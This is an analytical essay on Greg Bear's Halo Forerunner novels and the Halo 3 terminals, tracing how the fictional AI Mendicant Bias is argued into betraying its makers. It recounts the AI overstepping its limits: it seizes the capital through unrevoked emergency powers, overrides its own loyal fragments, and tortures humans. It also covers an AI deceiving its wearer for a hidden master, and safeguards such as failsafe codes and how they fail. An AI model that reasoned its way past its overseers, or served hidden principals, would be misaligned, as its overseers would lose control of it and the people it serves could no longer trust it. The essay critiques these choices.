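# Greg Bear's Halo Forerunner Saga: Mendicant Bias, the ancillas and an AI's betrayal of its makers

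## The story before the novels: the Halo 3 terminals and Bear's commission

The Forerunner Saga is a trilogy of science fiction novels by the American writer Greg Bear: *Cryptum* (2011), *Primordium* (2012) and *Silentium* (2013). The books belong to Halo, a video game series in which 26th-century human soldiers fight among the relics of a much older civilisation. The trilogy tells how that civilisation ended. Much of the blame falls on Mendicant Bias, an artificial intelligence that joined the parasite its makers had built it to fight.

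The makers are the Forerunners, who ruled the galaxy about 100,000 years before the games. They justified their rule with a doctrine called the Mantle, which gave them the duty of protecting all life. The parasite, the Flood, infects thinking beings and absorbs their memories, so it grows more intelligent as it spreads. Once it has absorbed enough minds, it forms a single intelligence called the Gravemind. An ordinary army is almost certain to lose to the Flood, because each fallen soldier becomes part of it and adds his knowledge to it.

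After some 300 years of war, the Forerunners resort to the Halo Array, a set of ring-shaped weapons that kill thinking life over a wide range, leaving the Flood nothing to infect. Most of the story follows two Forerunners. The Didact is the general who leads the defence. The Librarian, whom he loves, travels among threatened worlds and catalogues their species so that life can return after the war.

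The setting and the AI Mendicant Bias both predate Bear's novels. Mendicant Bias comes from *Halo 3*, made by Bungie and released by Microsoft in 2007, and from "Iris", an online game that advertised it. Late in *Halo 3*, the player can find seven terminals, Forerunner computer screens that display pages of text, in out-of-the-way corners. *H3:Terminals*, a page on the fan-run encyclopedia Halopedia, transcribes them and explains how they work. Each terminal opens with a document from the war, which a second text then overwrites. On Easy, Normal and Heroic difficulty, the second text is usually an exchange of letters between the Librarian and the Didact. On Legendary, the hardest difficulty, it is about Mendicant Bias. Players on the easier settings therefore learn of the betrayal late and from outside, much as the Didact did.

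In the letters transcribed in Halopedia's *H3:Terminals/Three*, the Didact announces that the Forerunners have built Mendicant Bias, an AI of the contender class, their most powerful type. He has also noticed that the Flood retreats or slows its growth only when something threatens the core of its collective mind, because the mind then pulls its scattered parts back around itself as a shield. Mendicant Bias is therefore to attack the core, far outside the Forerunners' defensive line, while the fleets strike the infection elsewhere with weapons they had so far held back for fear of harming survivors. The Didact admits that this plan is riskier than the Array, and the Librarian calls it futile and suicidal. They argue about the risk of defeat, but neither raises the possibility that the AI might change sides. In the next letters, transcribed in Halopedia's *H3:Terminals/Four*, thousands of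 infected ships turn towards the line, and the Didact reports in a single sentence that Mendicant Bias has stopped communicating.

### The 43-year conversation

The Legendary texts of Terminals 3 and 4 show what happened in between. They record a conversation between Mendicant Bias and a speaker whom Halopedia identifies as the Flood. According to Halopedia's *Mendicant Bias*, later Halo works make the speaker the Primordial, a captive that speaks for the Flood. Near the end, the AI says its study has lasted 379,807 hours, or about 43.3 years. Only a page or two of the conversation survives, and words are missing throughout, often pronouns, so the meaning of some lines has to be reconstructed.

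The surviving part of Terminal 3 begins in the middle of a dispute about who may decide for a whole civilisation. The Flood holds that the Forerunners' leaders cannot recognise the universe's inevitable course. Mendicant Bias wonders whether an elected few might choose the path for everyone. The Flood then asks what the Forerunners are so afraid of, since it wants to deliver every living being from death, weakness and loneliness. Mendicant Bias replies that people have been offered this so-called immortality and resisted to the very end.

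That objection is about consent, and the Flood never answers it. It grants that the Forerunners are doing what they think is right, but says they have a worm's-eye view. It can then treat the victims' resistance as a sign of how little they see rather than as a reason not to infect them.

Mendicant Bias goes on defending its makers for a while, but it now explains their opinion to the Flood without claiming that the opinion is true. It says they must think the crisis very grave, or they would not have built Mendicant Bias, and that they "obviously view" the Flood's conduct as that of an aggressor species.

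The Flood then asks why the Forerunners chose Mendicant Bias as their executioner, and suggests that they may have been crying out for help without knowing it. Mendicant Bias remarks that the Flood has brought this up before, and supposes that they simply chose the most versatile instrument available. The Flood tells it to look at its own topology, the way its parts connect. The Forerunners wanted something that could decide faster and better than they could, and they arrived at a distributed network, a mind spread over many places like the Flood itself. Mendicant Bias, with some excitement, takes this as a sign that the same thing has evolved twice in one galaxy.

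The Flood corrects Mendicant Bias, saying that the AI is one intelligence running in many instances, while the Flood is a compound of a thousand billion minds in as many bodies. This is candid, and it should weaken the comparison a good deal, because an AI can run in many places without absorbing anyone. Mendicant Bias then raises one more doubt, but the line is too damaged to follow.

The Flood then gives a history of the universe. In its account, the strong nuclear force made particles condense, gravity made stars, and self-replicating chemistry followed just as inevitably. The Flood's arrival begins the third great stage of evolution. Mendicant Bias's reply has gaps, but it seems to concede most of the argument. It says that its stubborn creators pursue the same goal by preserving genetic diversity, and that the Flood looks like a more direct path to it. But the Librarian catalogues species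 so that many different creatures will survive, and the Flood would merge them all into one. The two goals match only if they are described too broadly to include the variety she is trying to save.

Mendicant Bias could have agreed with all of this and still followed its orders. In Terminal 4, the Flood addresses those orders by suggesting that the Forerunners may have chosen to leave the decision to an impartial outsider and cast Mendicant Bias as an "arbiter". An arbiter may rule against the party that appointed it. If that was the job all along, siding with the Flood is no longer disobedience, and the AI can betray its makers while carrying out what it believes is their deeper wish.

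Mendicant Bias answers that its makers created it to study the Flood as a problem to be solved, that it has done so for all those hours, and that they could have decided from the data alone if they had wished. Then it asks who it is, or who they are, to obstruct the next stage in the evolution of the universe. The Flood replies only "Elucidate", and the AI makes the rest of the argument itself. It says that its makers are beholden to ancient myths and that it does not matter where they claim their authority comes from. It concludes that they stand in the way of universal evolution and must go, however well they mean, and it puts everything it has at the Flood's disposal.

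The argument is weak. If the Flood's victory is as inevitable as gravity, nobody can obstruct it and the Flood doesn't need an AI's help. If the Forerunners can obstruct it, it is not inevitable, and whether to help remains an open question. Even an inevitable outcome may be bad. Mendicant Bias makes none of these points in the surviving lines, although it is supposed to be the most capable mind its makers ever produced. Better arguments may have been in the missing lines, or the writers may have wanted a clever machine to fall for a poor argument that it had heard for 43 years. Either way, the Flood seems to persuade the AI mainly by redescribing facts it already has about its makers, its own design and its purpose. The Flood adds hardly any new facts, and nothing in the exchange suggests that it tampers with the AI's workings.

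### Rampancy and remorse

Terminal 5 holds Mendicant Bias's declaration of war on its makers, and Halopedia's *H3:Terminals/Five* gives four versions of it, one for each difficulty setting. All four end with the same official log entry, which confirms the contender AI as "rampant", the Halo franchise's word for an AI's breakdown into hostility or instability. That diagnosis fits poorly with a dialogue in which the AI reasons its way, however badly, to a decision. It also lets the Forerunners avoid asking whether a sound machine could have reached the same conclusion.

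Mendicant Bias's stated motive differs between the declarations. On Easy, it passes judgment without joy, out of necessity, and claims to withdraw the Mantle from the Forerunners with more consideration than went into granting it. On Normal, it kills them all and enjoys it, calling them vermin and welcoming them back to the Stone Age. On Heroic, it is the willing instrument of a nature that cries out for their destruction. On Legendary, it scorns their history and the Mantle, which it says they use as an excuse for holding back nature's refinement, and promises that death will cure their ignorance. The anger does not rise with the difficulty, since the cruellest text appears on Normal, the second-easiest setting. The log entries have identical time stamps, so the four could be parts of one long message or alternative accounts of the same moment, and the texts don't settle which. The Legendary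 and Heroic versions fit the dialogue best. Nothing in the dialogue prepares the reader for the enjoyment on Normal, which is the version that looks most like a breakdown.

In attacking the Mantle, Mendicant Bias accuses the Forerunners of gluttony, arrogance and navel-gazing, but the terminals also contain evidence for its case that it doesn't use. In Halopedia's transcript, a log in Terminal 1 describes a fleet that bombarded a whole planet from orbit to deny it to the Flood, after evacuating about 1.36 million people, which the log gives as .0006% of the population. The document that opens Terminal 5 proposes making this a policy, stripping life from inhabited worlds to cut firebreaks through Forerunner space. The Forerunners, who had sworn to protect life, were thus already bombarding inhabited planets before they fired the Array.

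Part of Mendicant Bias survived its defeat. An undated security report in Terminal 3, shown on the Legendary setting, describes a personality construct retrieved from the AI and kept in a sealed partition. Containment failed for 3.13 seconds, and within 42 minutes two unrelated systems showed anomalies, one of which was a search of the central archives that nobody could trace. An unnamed presence leaves short messages as the player shuts the terminals down. In Terminal 4 it announces that it has found a lost shard of itself and that nothing can now stop it from being reconstituted.

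The presence identifies itself as Mendicant Bias in the last terminal. In the Legendary message, reproduced in Halopedia's *H3:Terminals/Seven*, it addresses the "Reclaimer", who is the Master Chief, the human soldier the player controls. It wants atonement and offers to make his path out as safe as it can, but it expects no absolution because one life hardly balances billions. By its own account, Offensive Bias, the AI that the Forerunners sent against it and that destroyed it, was a far cruder implement, whereas its own weakness was an unintended "capacity" to choose the Flood.

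The Forerunners' diagnosis of rampancy means the machine broke down, but Mendicant Bias's own account implies that it worked and that its makers had built something freer than they intended. That freedom also makes its atonement possible, as Mendicant Bias half admits when it jokes that the Reclaimer will accuse it of making a habit of turning on its masters. An AI that couldn't choose the Flood might also have been unable to leave it. The apology is thin in one respect, though, because Mendicant Bias wants its makers to know that it has changed but never explains why, or where the Flood's argument went wrong. The dialogue also doesn't explain what had kept the AI obedient before it defected, or who supervised it during four decades of talks with the enemy.

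### Bear's commission

Those gaps remained when 343 Industries, the Microsoft studio that took over Halo from Bungie, decided to tell the Forerunners' history in novels. The trilogy was public knowledge by April 2009, according to Engadget (2010). Bear was a prestigious choice. SF Encyclopedia's *Bear, Greg* counts six novels between 1985 and 1990 whose importance to hard science fiction, the branch that keeps closest to real science, "would be hard to overrate". Accounts differ on who suggested him. Halopedia's *Greg Bear* credits Eric Raab, 343's contact at the publisher Tor, while others credit Frank O'Connor, who directed the franchise at 343. Bear had already turned down an invitation to write a Halo short story because he wanted to write a full-length novel.

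In Gizmodo's *Behold the cover to Greg Bear’s first Halo novel*, O'Connor said that at the first meeting 343 asked Bear for "a classic Greg Bear giant" in the vein of his big space novels *Eon* and *Anvil of Stars*, inspired by the mysteries of the games. O'Connor insisted that the studio had not forced a template on Bear, though it had many discussions with him about the Forerunners, the Flood, the Array and the state of humanity in the distant past. Bear described the job modestly. In Kotaku's *How Video Games Changed Our Science Fiction Fantasy*, he called it an honour to help the current masters of Halo realise the game's origin story. In *Writing Halo and Science Fiction*, Bear (2011) wrote that with so many contributors, any work in that universe "must be a group effort".

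Much of the plot was fixed before Bear began, because the terminals had already supplied the Didact, the Librarian, the defection of Mendicant Bias and the firing of the Array. In the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* (2012), from his website's message board, he points out that the Librarian came from the terminal dialogues. When a reader asked whether the books counted as much as the games, he replied that 343 Industries "determines what's canon, of course". He also described working intensively with the studio to allow real creativity while fitting what it needed for its next game, *Halo 4*.

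The novels fit less closely with the older material. One reader complained that they rewrote Bungie's fiction and asked for consistency with the *Halo 3* terminals. Bear replied that "we did our best to mesh the universes". Another reader noticed that in the terminals the Librarian seems to discover humanity on Earth, whereas in the novels the Forerunners had fought a war against humans long before. Bear hoped that *Silentium* would answer this reader. The terminals are therefore not a reliable guide to the novels' events, even where the names are the same.

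In the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* (2014), Bear recalls that it was his idea to have two Didacts, the original general and a younger Forerunner who carries a copy of his mind, and that 343 quickly supported it. He also suggested the word "geas", an old Irish term for a binding obligation, which the novels use for commands that the Librarian plants in human genes. He connected the original Didact's turn to villainy with the game, saying the character grew darker as *Halo 4* developed, while Bear was writing *Silentium*. He did not claim there to have invented Mendicant Bias.

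Still, Bear had written about thinking machines before. A computer becomes self-aware in his *Queen of Angels* (1990), and in Lightspeed's *Greg Bear*, an interview from shortly before *Cryptum* appeared, he traces artificial intelligence through his fiction from *Mariposa* to *Moving Mars*. He mentions it only in passing and doesn't say there whether such machines could be trusted.

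## Cryptum (2011): AIs as servants, and the attack on the capital

Mendicant Bias attacks the Forerunner capital around page 300 of the 352-page *Cryptum*. Until then, Bear mostly follows one young Forerunner and the AIs in his armour. Through them the reader learns how Forerunners normally relate to their machines, a subject the terminals had barely covered.

The narrator, Bornstellar Makes Eternal Lasting, comes from a family of Builders, the highest Forerunner caste. He would rather hunt for relics of the Precursors, the vanished older species that made the Forerunners, than learn the family trade. His father has sent him to live with a family of Miners on Edom (Mars), hoping they will teach him discipline.

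### The voice in the armour

The Forerunners call an AI an "ancilla", which is Latin for a maid or female slave, according to Halopedia's *Ancilla*. Bornstellar's lives in his armour. In the opening chapters, Bear describes how this armour protects and treats its wearer, can feed him for a time, removes the need for sleep and accounts for much of the Forerunners' long lifespan. Adults also use it to reach the Domain, their shared store of knowledge and experience. The ancilla is the armour's "disembodied intelligence and memory", and Bornstellar perceives her as a small bluish figure at the back of his thoughts. She has no name. Most personal ancillas look like blue female Forerunners, according to Halopedia, but the form depends on the wearer. When two humans put on Forerunner armour later in the book, each gets an ancilla that looks like a human female.

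Bornstellar's ancilla tutors him and looks after the records of the family she belongs to. She answers his questions about human history, leads him through the alleys of a strange city and knows where to find old money when he has none. She also traces his rebelliousness to its roots and notices a pattern in his questions, and he later says she "measured and judged" him. The armour stores the last few hours of its wearer's mental patterns, which his family preserves if he dies. A Forerunner can therefore hide very little from a machine he wears for much of his life.

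Forerunners mature through engineered physical changes called mutations. Before the first mutation, the ancilla is easy to see and consult. Afterwards, according to Halopedia, which cites pages 159 and 160, the wearer must work harder to reach it, because an adult should need less attention and the ancilla can use its capacity for other tasks. This makes sense for raising children, but it also means that Forerunners see their ancillas least once they are old enough to hold power.

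### From armour to Contender-class

When the novel came out, the official website Halo Waypoint published a glossary, which Halopedia reproduces word for word. The glossary defines an ancilla as a "highly-advanced but purpose-scaled" AI housed in armour, machines, buildings and ships. "Purpose-scaled" presumably means each is only as intelligent as its job requires. Even fairly low-ranking ancillas can carry a good deal of responsibility, since the engineers who tame young stars work with third-class ones.

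Far above these are the metarchs, which serve only the Council, the Forerunners' governing body. According to the glossary, there are fewer than five at any time, while Halopedia's *Metarch-class ancilla* gives a legal limit of five. Each metarch coordinates a metarchy, a vast network of lesser ancillas, and the metarch heading the Council's network reports directly to the chief councillor. Halopedia's *Metarchy*, citing page 311, states that this network runs everything in the capital, including its defence.

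According to the glossary, the capital has trillions of ancillas and roughly 100,000 Forerunners, or at least ten million ancillas for each Forerunner. The Forerunners cannot supervise so many machines individually, so they have to rely on the few ancillas at the top to keep the rest in order.

Mendicant Bias belongs to the Contender class, which ranks higher still. According to Halopedia's *Contender-class artificial intelligence*, an AI of this class consists of many minds working in step and can post fragments of itself in different places, where they operate independently. According to the glossary, Mendicant Bias coordinates control of the Halos under the authority of the Council and the Master Builder, Faber, who heads the Builders and is the chief advocate of the Halo Array.

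This greatly changes the story in the terminals. There, the Didact offered Mendicant Bias as an alternative to the Array, whereas in the novels the AI runs the Array, so whoever wins its loyalty also gets the weapon. The novels also make the AI much older. According to Halopedia, Faber and the Didact created it together more than a thousand years before the end of the war. Halopedia also reports that the franchise later explained such differences by saying Mendicant Bias had tampered with the terminal texts. The legal limit on metarchs suggests that somebody had once worried about giving a few machines too much power, yet the Forerunners gave their most dangerous weapon to a machine more powerful than any metarch.

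### Whom an ancilla serves

They did so because they hardly considered disobedience possible. Forerunners regard ancillas as little more than tools and have almost never heard of one rebelling, according to Halopedia, which cites page 18 of *Cryptum*. According to page 308 of *Silentium*, they built at least some ancillas to enjoy their servitude. Bornstellar suspects at one point that his adventure is going too smoothly, but he can't believe an ancilla would lead a Forerunner into a trap, since that would go against its design, programming and everything else about its nature.

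He expects the ancilla his host father gave him on Edom to be a jailer, but for two years she teaches him well and with a dry wit. She then opens the family's archives to him, and there he finds lore about the Precursors that other Forerunners have forgotten or discourage. As he climbs a volcano, she breaks what he calls "ancilla code" and confesses that she served the Librarian a thousand years ago. The Librarian's foundation had supposedly erased her memory of that time before trading her to the Miners, but the memory has come back. She tells him that he might find what he seeks on the next planet, Erde-Tyrene (Earth), where the Librarian keeps the last humans.

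The ancilla drops hints and lets Bornstellar decide that the treasure must be a great one, so she doesn't seem to need an outright lie. With her help he stows away on a supply ship, and she steers him to a market where he finds two human guides, Chakas and Riser. They take him across a lake full of creatures enraged by electrical fields, so he has to remove his armour. "This was anticipated," the ancilla tells him, and he doesn't ask by whom. When he later wants to know how the humans knew to expect him, he can't ask her, because the boat has left with the armour on board.

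The humans are carrying out the Librarian's wishes too, because of the geas in their genes. On the island at the centre of the lake they sing a strange song, and a sealed chamber begins to open. Riser then insists that there was no song. Bornstellar came for treasure but has woken the Didact, a general and the Librarian's husband, who went into hibernation in the chamber after losing a political struggle with the Builders over the Array.

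The host father has lost the boy in his care, and his ancilla has used his archives for a purpose he knew nothing about. The Librarian has her husband back. Bornstellar's position is harder to judge. He gets the adventure he wanted, and the ancilla chooses a route she thinks he is likely to survive, although the Librarian also needed him alive. He concludes that he was not the ancilla's master "and never had been".

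If he is right, the ancilla has been perfectly obedient, and the rule that ancillas serve their masters faithfully still holds. But the wearer can't tell from the rule who the master is. Two years of good service would have looked the same whether she was working for Bornstellar, his host father or the Librarian. Erasing her memory didn't settle the question either, because something restored it. She openly broke the code only when she confessed, and the confession was itself part of leading him on.

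The ancillas that replace her are worse company. Halopedia's *Bornstellar's ancilla* traces them through the book. Bornstellar loses one to AI suppressors, software that soldiers use to disable an enemy's ancillas. The Forerunners therefore had weapons against AIs, but kept them for their opponents' machines. The next is a simple, neuter ancilla from a family yacht, which he finds a shallow parody of the Librarian's. In chapter 32, at the capital, he gets the Librarian's ancilla back. She has lost contact with the Librarian and the Didact, and can now serve him without hidden motives. She seems to become his because nobody else is giving her orders any more, since her wit and apparent fondness for him had not made her loyal before.

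Bear did not take her story much further. When a reader asked in December 2012 whether she would return in *Silentium*, he replied in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* that he had "a new cast of characters to deal with".

### Charum Hakkor and the missing Halo

Once awake, the Didact takes Bornstellar and the two humans to Charum Hakkor, a world full of Precursor structures that everyone had thought indestructible. According to Halopedia's synopsis, they find all the structures in ruins. Something killed all neurologically complex life in the system some decades earlier, and a prisoner the Didact feared is gone.

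The cause was the first test of a Halo. Halopedia summarises the details from pages 190 to 192 of *Primordium*. Mendicant Bias carried out the test with the Council's authority, using a single ring set to cover the whole system. The blast also broke the prison that held the Primordial, which nobody had expected. Mendicant Bias was still following orders, but its obedience didn't prevent the harm because the people giving the orders didn't know what the weapon would do.

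The ring and Mendicant Bias then vanished. Bornstellar learns of this only gradually. The Master Builder captures his party at the world of the San'Shyuum, a species the Forerunners keep in quarantine, and sends him home to his family. There he overhears his father, who designed the Halos, discussing a lost ring and a powerful ancilla that disappeared with it. He also hears that the Master Builder has fired a Halo at the San'Shyuum to punish a rebellion.

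Readers have disagreed about which ring did this. In 2017, Halopedia said that the part of Mendicant Bias on the missing Halo had fired it on the Master Builder's orders and disappeared soon afterwards. The current Halopedia article attributes the firing to a second ring, because the Master Builder already seemed to be searching desperately for the first. The later reading fits the plot better. It also means that the AI that attacks the capital was already out of its makers' control before this massacre, and that the Master Builder kept using Halos after losing one and the AI that ran it.

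The Council puts him on trial for the attack on the San'Shyuum, which it considers a grave violation of the Mantle. Meanwhile, the Forerunners move the other eleven Halos into orbit around the capital as they decide whether to scrap them. Each ring carries a fragment of the missing AI.

### The attack on the capital

Mendicant Bias interrupts the trial by arriving with the lost Halo. It enters the capital's systems using emergency authority that the Forerunners had granted it and apparently never withdrew in the decades since it vanished. It shuts down the ancillas and security machines, then takes over the councillors' armour so that they can't move. This is a hostile use of much the same power that Bornstellar lists among the armour's benefits in the first chapter, where he says it can suspend its wearer in an emergency until rescue comes.

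Halopedia's *Council security*, citing page 256, notes that the Council's military ancillas could replace Forerunner commanders in an emergency. This precaution is reasonable if the danger comes from outside and the commanders are dead or cut off, but it is useless when the danger is the machine with the emergency powers. The capital's trillions of ancillas could not restrain Mendicant Bias either, since it could switch them all off.

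One safeguard does work, a failsafe code known to the Didact. The Didact sponsored Bornstellar's first mutation and left a copy of his own mind in him. When Mendicant Bias seizes Bornstellar's armour and confronts him, the copy answers through him, addressing the AI by name and explaining that the Didact chose the name, which means "beggar after knowledge". "Mendicant" does come from the Latin for begging, and it suits an AI that learned so much from a prisoner, since a beggar has to take what others choose to give him. The copy doesn't explain "Bias", which means a leaning to one side. It then speaks the failsafe code, and Mendicant Bias shuts down for a time (p. 303).

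The Forerunners deserve little credit for this. The Master Builder had left the Didact to die after the Didact refused to hand over the codes for activating other Contender-class AIs (p. 339). The shutdown code reached the courtroom only because Bornstellar had woken the Didact, which he did because the Librarian's ancilla deceived him. The ancilla's hidden loyalty helped to save these people, though they would have considered it a malfunction.

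The code frees the capital's systems but doesn't end the attack, because Mendicant Bias is in more than one place. According to Halopedia's *Fate of Maethrillian*, which uses a later name for the capital, Mendicant Bias overrides its own uncorrupted fragments on five rings and starts to charge all of their weapons. One shot would be enough, and with five rings charging, one is likely to fire even if the fleet destroys the others. Seven rings stay under Forerunner control. That makes twelve in total, so the five presumably include the ring on which Mendicant Bias arrived, although another Halopedia summary counts five besides that one.

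Some of the fragments on the rings resist Mendicant Bias even though they are parts of the same AI, which suggests that its design alone did not make it a traitor. Dividing the AI among the rings gave some of its parts a chance to refuse, and this is the closest the book comes to a safeguard that worked as the Forerunners might have hoped. But it was not enough, because five of the fragments lost control of their rings and a single ring could kill everyone.

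The monitors cause a different problem. A monitor is an ancilla in a floating robotic shell, usually the caretaker of an installation, and the Halos' monitors have instructions to defend their rings against any threat. When the Forerunner fleet attacks the stolen rings, the monitors send armed machines against it. They are following a rule that the Forerunners wrote without anticipating that they would need to destroy the rings themselves. The monitors aren't rampant, and nobody has persuaded them to turn on the Forerunners.

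The seven loyal Halos have orders to escape through a portal to the greater Ark, the installation where the Forerunners build the rings. Only one gets through, badly damaged. Another breaks up when a fortress ship comes out of the portal as the ring is entering, and the portal then collapses under the strain of so much traffic. Bornstellar escapes with the help of his ancilla and the Didact's memories. *Primordium* later reveals that the ring Mendicant Bias brought fired on the capital (p. 272), and *Silentium* that some councillors survived deep inside it (p. 18).

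### What the book leaves open

*Cryptum* ends without explaining why Mendicant Bias did any of this. In the last pages, Bornstellar draws on the Didact's memory of an old conversation with the prisoner, who claimed to be the last Precursor and said that the Forerunners had wiped out their own makers. That gives the prisoner a motive for revenge but doesn't explain why the AI would help. Readers who knew the terminals could guess that the prisoner had persuaded it. Those who knew only the novel might think of the Librarian's ancilla and suspect that Mendicant Bias had also been serving a hidden master.

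In the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives*, Eric Frost, a reader who didn't know the games, asked Bear in May 2011 whether the prisoner actually controls the AI and what their plan is. Bear answered on 30 July that most of the things confusing Frost were "actually unresolved plot points awaiting later resolution", and that the second volume would address some of them.

Frost had read nearly everything Bear had published and said that none of it had left him so confused. Critics were divided over *Cryptum*. Nigel Seel, reviewing it for sciencefiction.com, found it unoriginal and fit only for die-hard Halo fans, and Hilary Williamson of Book Loons also thought only fans would like it. Missy Wadkins of the Portland Book Review compared it to an interesting history lesson and recommended it to all science fiction readers. Jason Hamilton of Story Hobby admired Bear for inventing a culture so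 unlike humanity's, and thought he told readers enough to hold their interest without giving too much away. Story Hobby called *Primordium* a big improvement but thought its plot was weak, while Book Loons found it slow and again best suited to people who already knew Halo.

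## Primordium (2012): why Mendicant Bias changed sides

*Primordium* explains the betrayal that *Cryptum* left open, but only after more than 300 pages about its narrator, Chakas, one of the two humans who guided Bornstellar to the Didact. He is a prisoner on one of the Master Builder's ships when Mendicant Bias attacks the capital. The battle destroys the ship, and his escape pod comes down on the Halo that the AI has stolen. In the opening chapter, he works out where he is from the horizon, which curves upward on both sides.

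### The people on the stolen Halo

Humans of many kinds live on the ring. The Librarian had moved their ancestors there to preserve them, but the Master Builder took over the ring to experiment with the Flood. Many of these humans seem immune to infection, so the Master Builder brings in more from Earth and searches their inherited memories for an explanation. The inhabitants call his research stations Palaces of Pain.

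After seizing the ring, Mendicant Bias and the Primordial keep the stations running and easily fill them by exploiting the geas, or genetic command, that every human born on the ring carries. Halopedia's *Lifeworker beacon* describes the egg-shaped machines, about fifty metres high, that broadcast these commands. Whoever controls a beacon can change its signal. One of the original commands was to bring any strange visitor to a research outpost. The new one is to go to a Palace of Pain (p. 184).

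Vinnevra, the girl who rescues Chakas, feels the new command as a wish to go somewhere safe. According to Halopedia's *Geas*, it can appear as pleasant images of food and shelter, or as a voice giving directions. She leads Chakas and her grandfather Gamelpar towards this refuge until they see a crowd walking into a station while the Primordial watches. They turn back, but she still feels the pull and can hardly resist it, even though she knows where it leads (p. 284).

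Other deceptions on the ring are meant kindly. A Forerunner named Genemender shelters the travellers in a village where the people have no smell and insects ignore them. The villagers are holograms of humans whose minds he has stored in machines to protect them from the Flood and the Master Builder. Genemender is also a hologram, and he intends to store Chakas too.

The Librarian's geas gave some humans the personality of an ancestor who fought the Forerunners. Everyone wants Chakas for the one he carries, that of Forthencho, the admiral who commanded humanity's last stand against the Didact. When the travellers reach Mendicant Bias, deep inside the ring, it searches Chakas's mind so painfully that he loses track of time. Halopedia's *Chakas* says that it makes him repeatedly relive journeys across the Halo, from memories that may be real or invented. It then tears out the ancestors with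 the Composer, a device that extracts minds from bodies, and puts them into monitors. It tells the humans that they can now join these old warriors in taking revenge on the Forerunners.

Mendicant Bias urgently needs the humans' help because the Forerunners programmed the ring to put itself on a collision course with a planet if it ever went rogue. Unlike most Forerunner precautions, this one did not depend on the AI's loyalty, and neither Mendicant Bias nor the Primordial can undo it. They need human minds at the controls to steer the ring so that the planet passes through the hole in its middle. Halopedia therefore suggests that the offer of revenge was partly a trick to win the humans' cooperation (pp. 313–314).

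Chakas hesitates, so Forthencho falsely tells the AI that he has accepted. Mendicant Bias believes this, although it has only just searched his mind. Then a Forerunner fleet arrives, led by the IsoDidact, as Bornstellar calls himself once the copy of the Didact's mind has taken control of him. He shuts Mendicant Bias down with a code and helps Chakas steer the ring past the planet. The fleet then moves the badly damaged Halo to the Ark for repair, according to Geeks of Doom's *Book Review Halo Primordium* (2012).

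### The Primordial's case

Mendicant Bias tells the IsoDidact that it changed sides to serve the Precursors, who created the Forerunners. "I fulfill the wishes of those who created us all," it says, and adds that the Forerunners have never done so (pp. 337–338).

The Primordial had taught Mendicant Bias this history. The Forerunners rose against the Precursors about ten million years ago and nearly exterminated them. They then ruled in the name of the Mantle, although the Precursors had chosen humanity to hold it. The Flood would test whether humans deserved it. According to Halopedia's *Gravemind*, which its editors flag as short of citations, the Primordial added that if life could not withstand the Flood, everyone would merge into one being without conflict or pain. Bear had imagined a similar merging in his earlier novel *Blood Music*, where intelligent cells absorb their hosts. When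 a reader pointed out the resemblance, he replied in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* that there were similarities, "which I'm having fun with".

Mendicant Bias checked the Primordial's story by searching the Domain, the Forerunners' store of knowledge. According to Halopedia, it found that the central charge was true and the Forerunners were acting against the Precursors' will. In *Silentium*, however, the Forerunners learn that the Precursors made the Domain. Mendicant Bias had therefore checked a Precursor's story in a Precursor archive, which was a weaker test than it seemed, although the later books confirm the story.

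The Forerunners could have prepared Mendicant Bias better. Ancient humans had questioned the same prisoner thousands of years earlier, and Halopedia's *Primordial* says that the prisoner's answers about the Flood led many of them to kill themselves. The Didact had questioned it too, but he told no one, not even his wife, what it said about the Precursors, because he thought the truth too destructive. The Master Builder then replaced the researchers with Mendicant Bias as interrogator. The AI therefore heard the worst fact about its makers from their enemy, and it checked the claim and found it true. The Didact's secrecy probably made the Primordial more persuasive.

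### New facts, manipulation or breakdown

One explanation of the betrayal is that Mendicant Bias kept its values and only learned new facts. It had always served its makers, and it discovered that they had makers of their own with an older claim. This explains why it searched the Domain and talks to the IsoDidact about duty.

But Mendicant Bias could learn from the Domain only who made whom, not whether anyone must obey the makers of his makers. If being created does impose a duty, Mendicant Bias owes it most directly to the Forerunners, yet it punishes them for turning on their creators by turning on its own. It might reply that the older authority outranks the newer, as a general outranks a captain, but that reply depends largely on whether the Primordial can speak for the Precursors.

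That is doubtful. Forerunner researchers could not determine what the creature was, and Forthencho thinks it was made from at least twelve beings (p. 326). *Silentium* explains that the Flood itself came from Precursors who had turned themselves into a powder, which spoiled over millions of years. When a reader described the captive's appearance, Bear agreed in the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* that this was what "a certain kind of Precursor" looks like, so there may have been other kinds. The captive was an altered survivor bent on revenge, which makes it weak evidence of what the whole species had wanted.

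A stronger mind may also have manipulated Mendicant Bias. The Primordial had a strong motive and decades in which to do it, and by the end of the interrogation, according to Halopedia, the AI called the Primordial master and let it direct the work on the ring. The fragments of Mendicant Bias that resisted in *Cryptum* had apparently not taken part in the conversation, which suggests that the conversation changed the AI's allegiance. But the conversation may have done this by giving Mendicant Bias facts that the fragments lacked, rather than by manipulation.

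The Primordial's main claim was true, which makes it harder to call its persuasion of Mendicant Bias manipulation. The altered geas makes Vinnevra want to walk into a Palace of Pain without giving her any reason to, whereas Mendicant Bias got reasons and had time to examine them. Still, a manipulator can mislead by choosing which true statements to tell. Halopedia's *Forerunner* cites page 194 of *Primordium* for the allegation that the Precursors had decided to eradicate the Forerunners, and page 209 of *Silentium* for a different Forerunner motive, the Precursors' decision to give humans the Mantle. If the allegation is right, the Forerunners may have begun by defending themselves, and the wishes that Mendicant Bias claims to fulfil included killing a species the Precursors had made.

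The Forerunners believe that the AI broke down. After recapturing it, they put it through a procedure to "correct" its rampancy (p. 356). A breakdown would explain its cruelty to the humans and the pleasure it takes in the irony of using them against its makers, but not the patient inquiry that came first. According to Halopedia, the AI became rampant only after the Primordial's arguments had persuaded it and it had deliberately succumbed to the logic plague, the Flood's means of corrupting minds through information. On that account the breakdown resulted from the AI's choice, which counts against the Forerunners' explanation. The cure also did not change its allegiance for good. Halopedia's *Terminal (Halo 3)* reports that according to *Silentium* the procedure succeeded, yet Mendicant Bias fights for the Flood again in that book.

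Manipulation through selected truths best explains why Mendicant Bias changed sides. The facts were real, but the Primordial seems to have supplied the AI's view of what those facts required it to do. Rampancy may account for some of the cruelty that followed.

Even if every fact was right, the conclusion needed much more support. The Forerunners Mendicant Bias tried to kill at the capital were born millions of years after the crime, and most knew nothing about it. A false claim to the Mantle might justify removing them from power, but it doesn't justify letting a parasite consume them, let alone the galaxy's other species.

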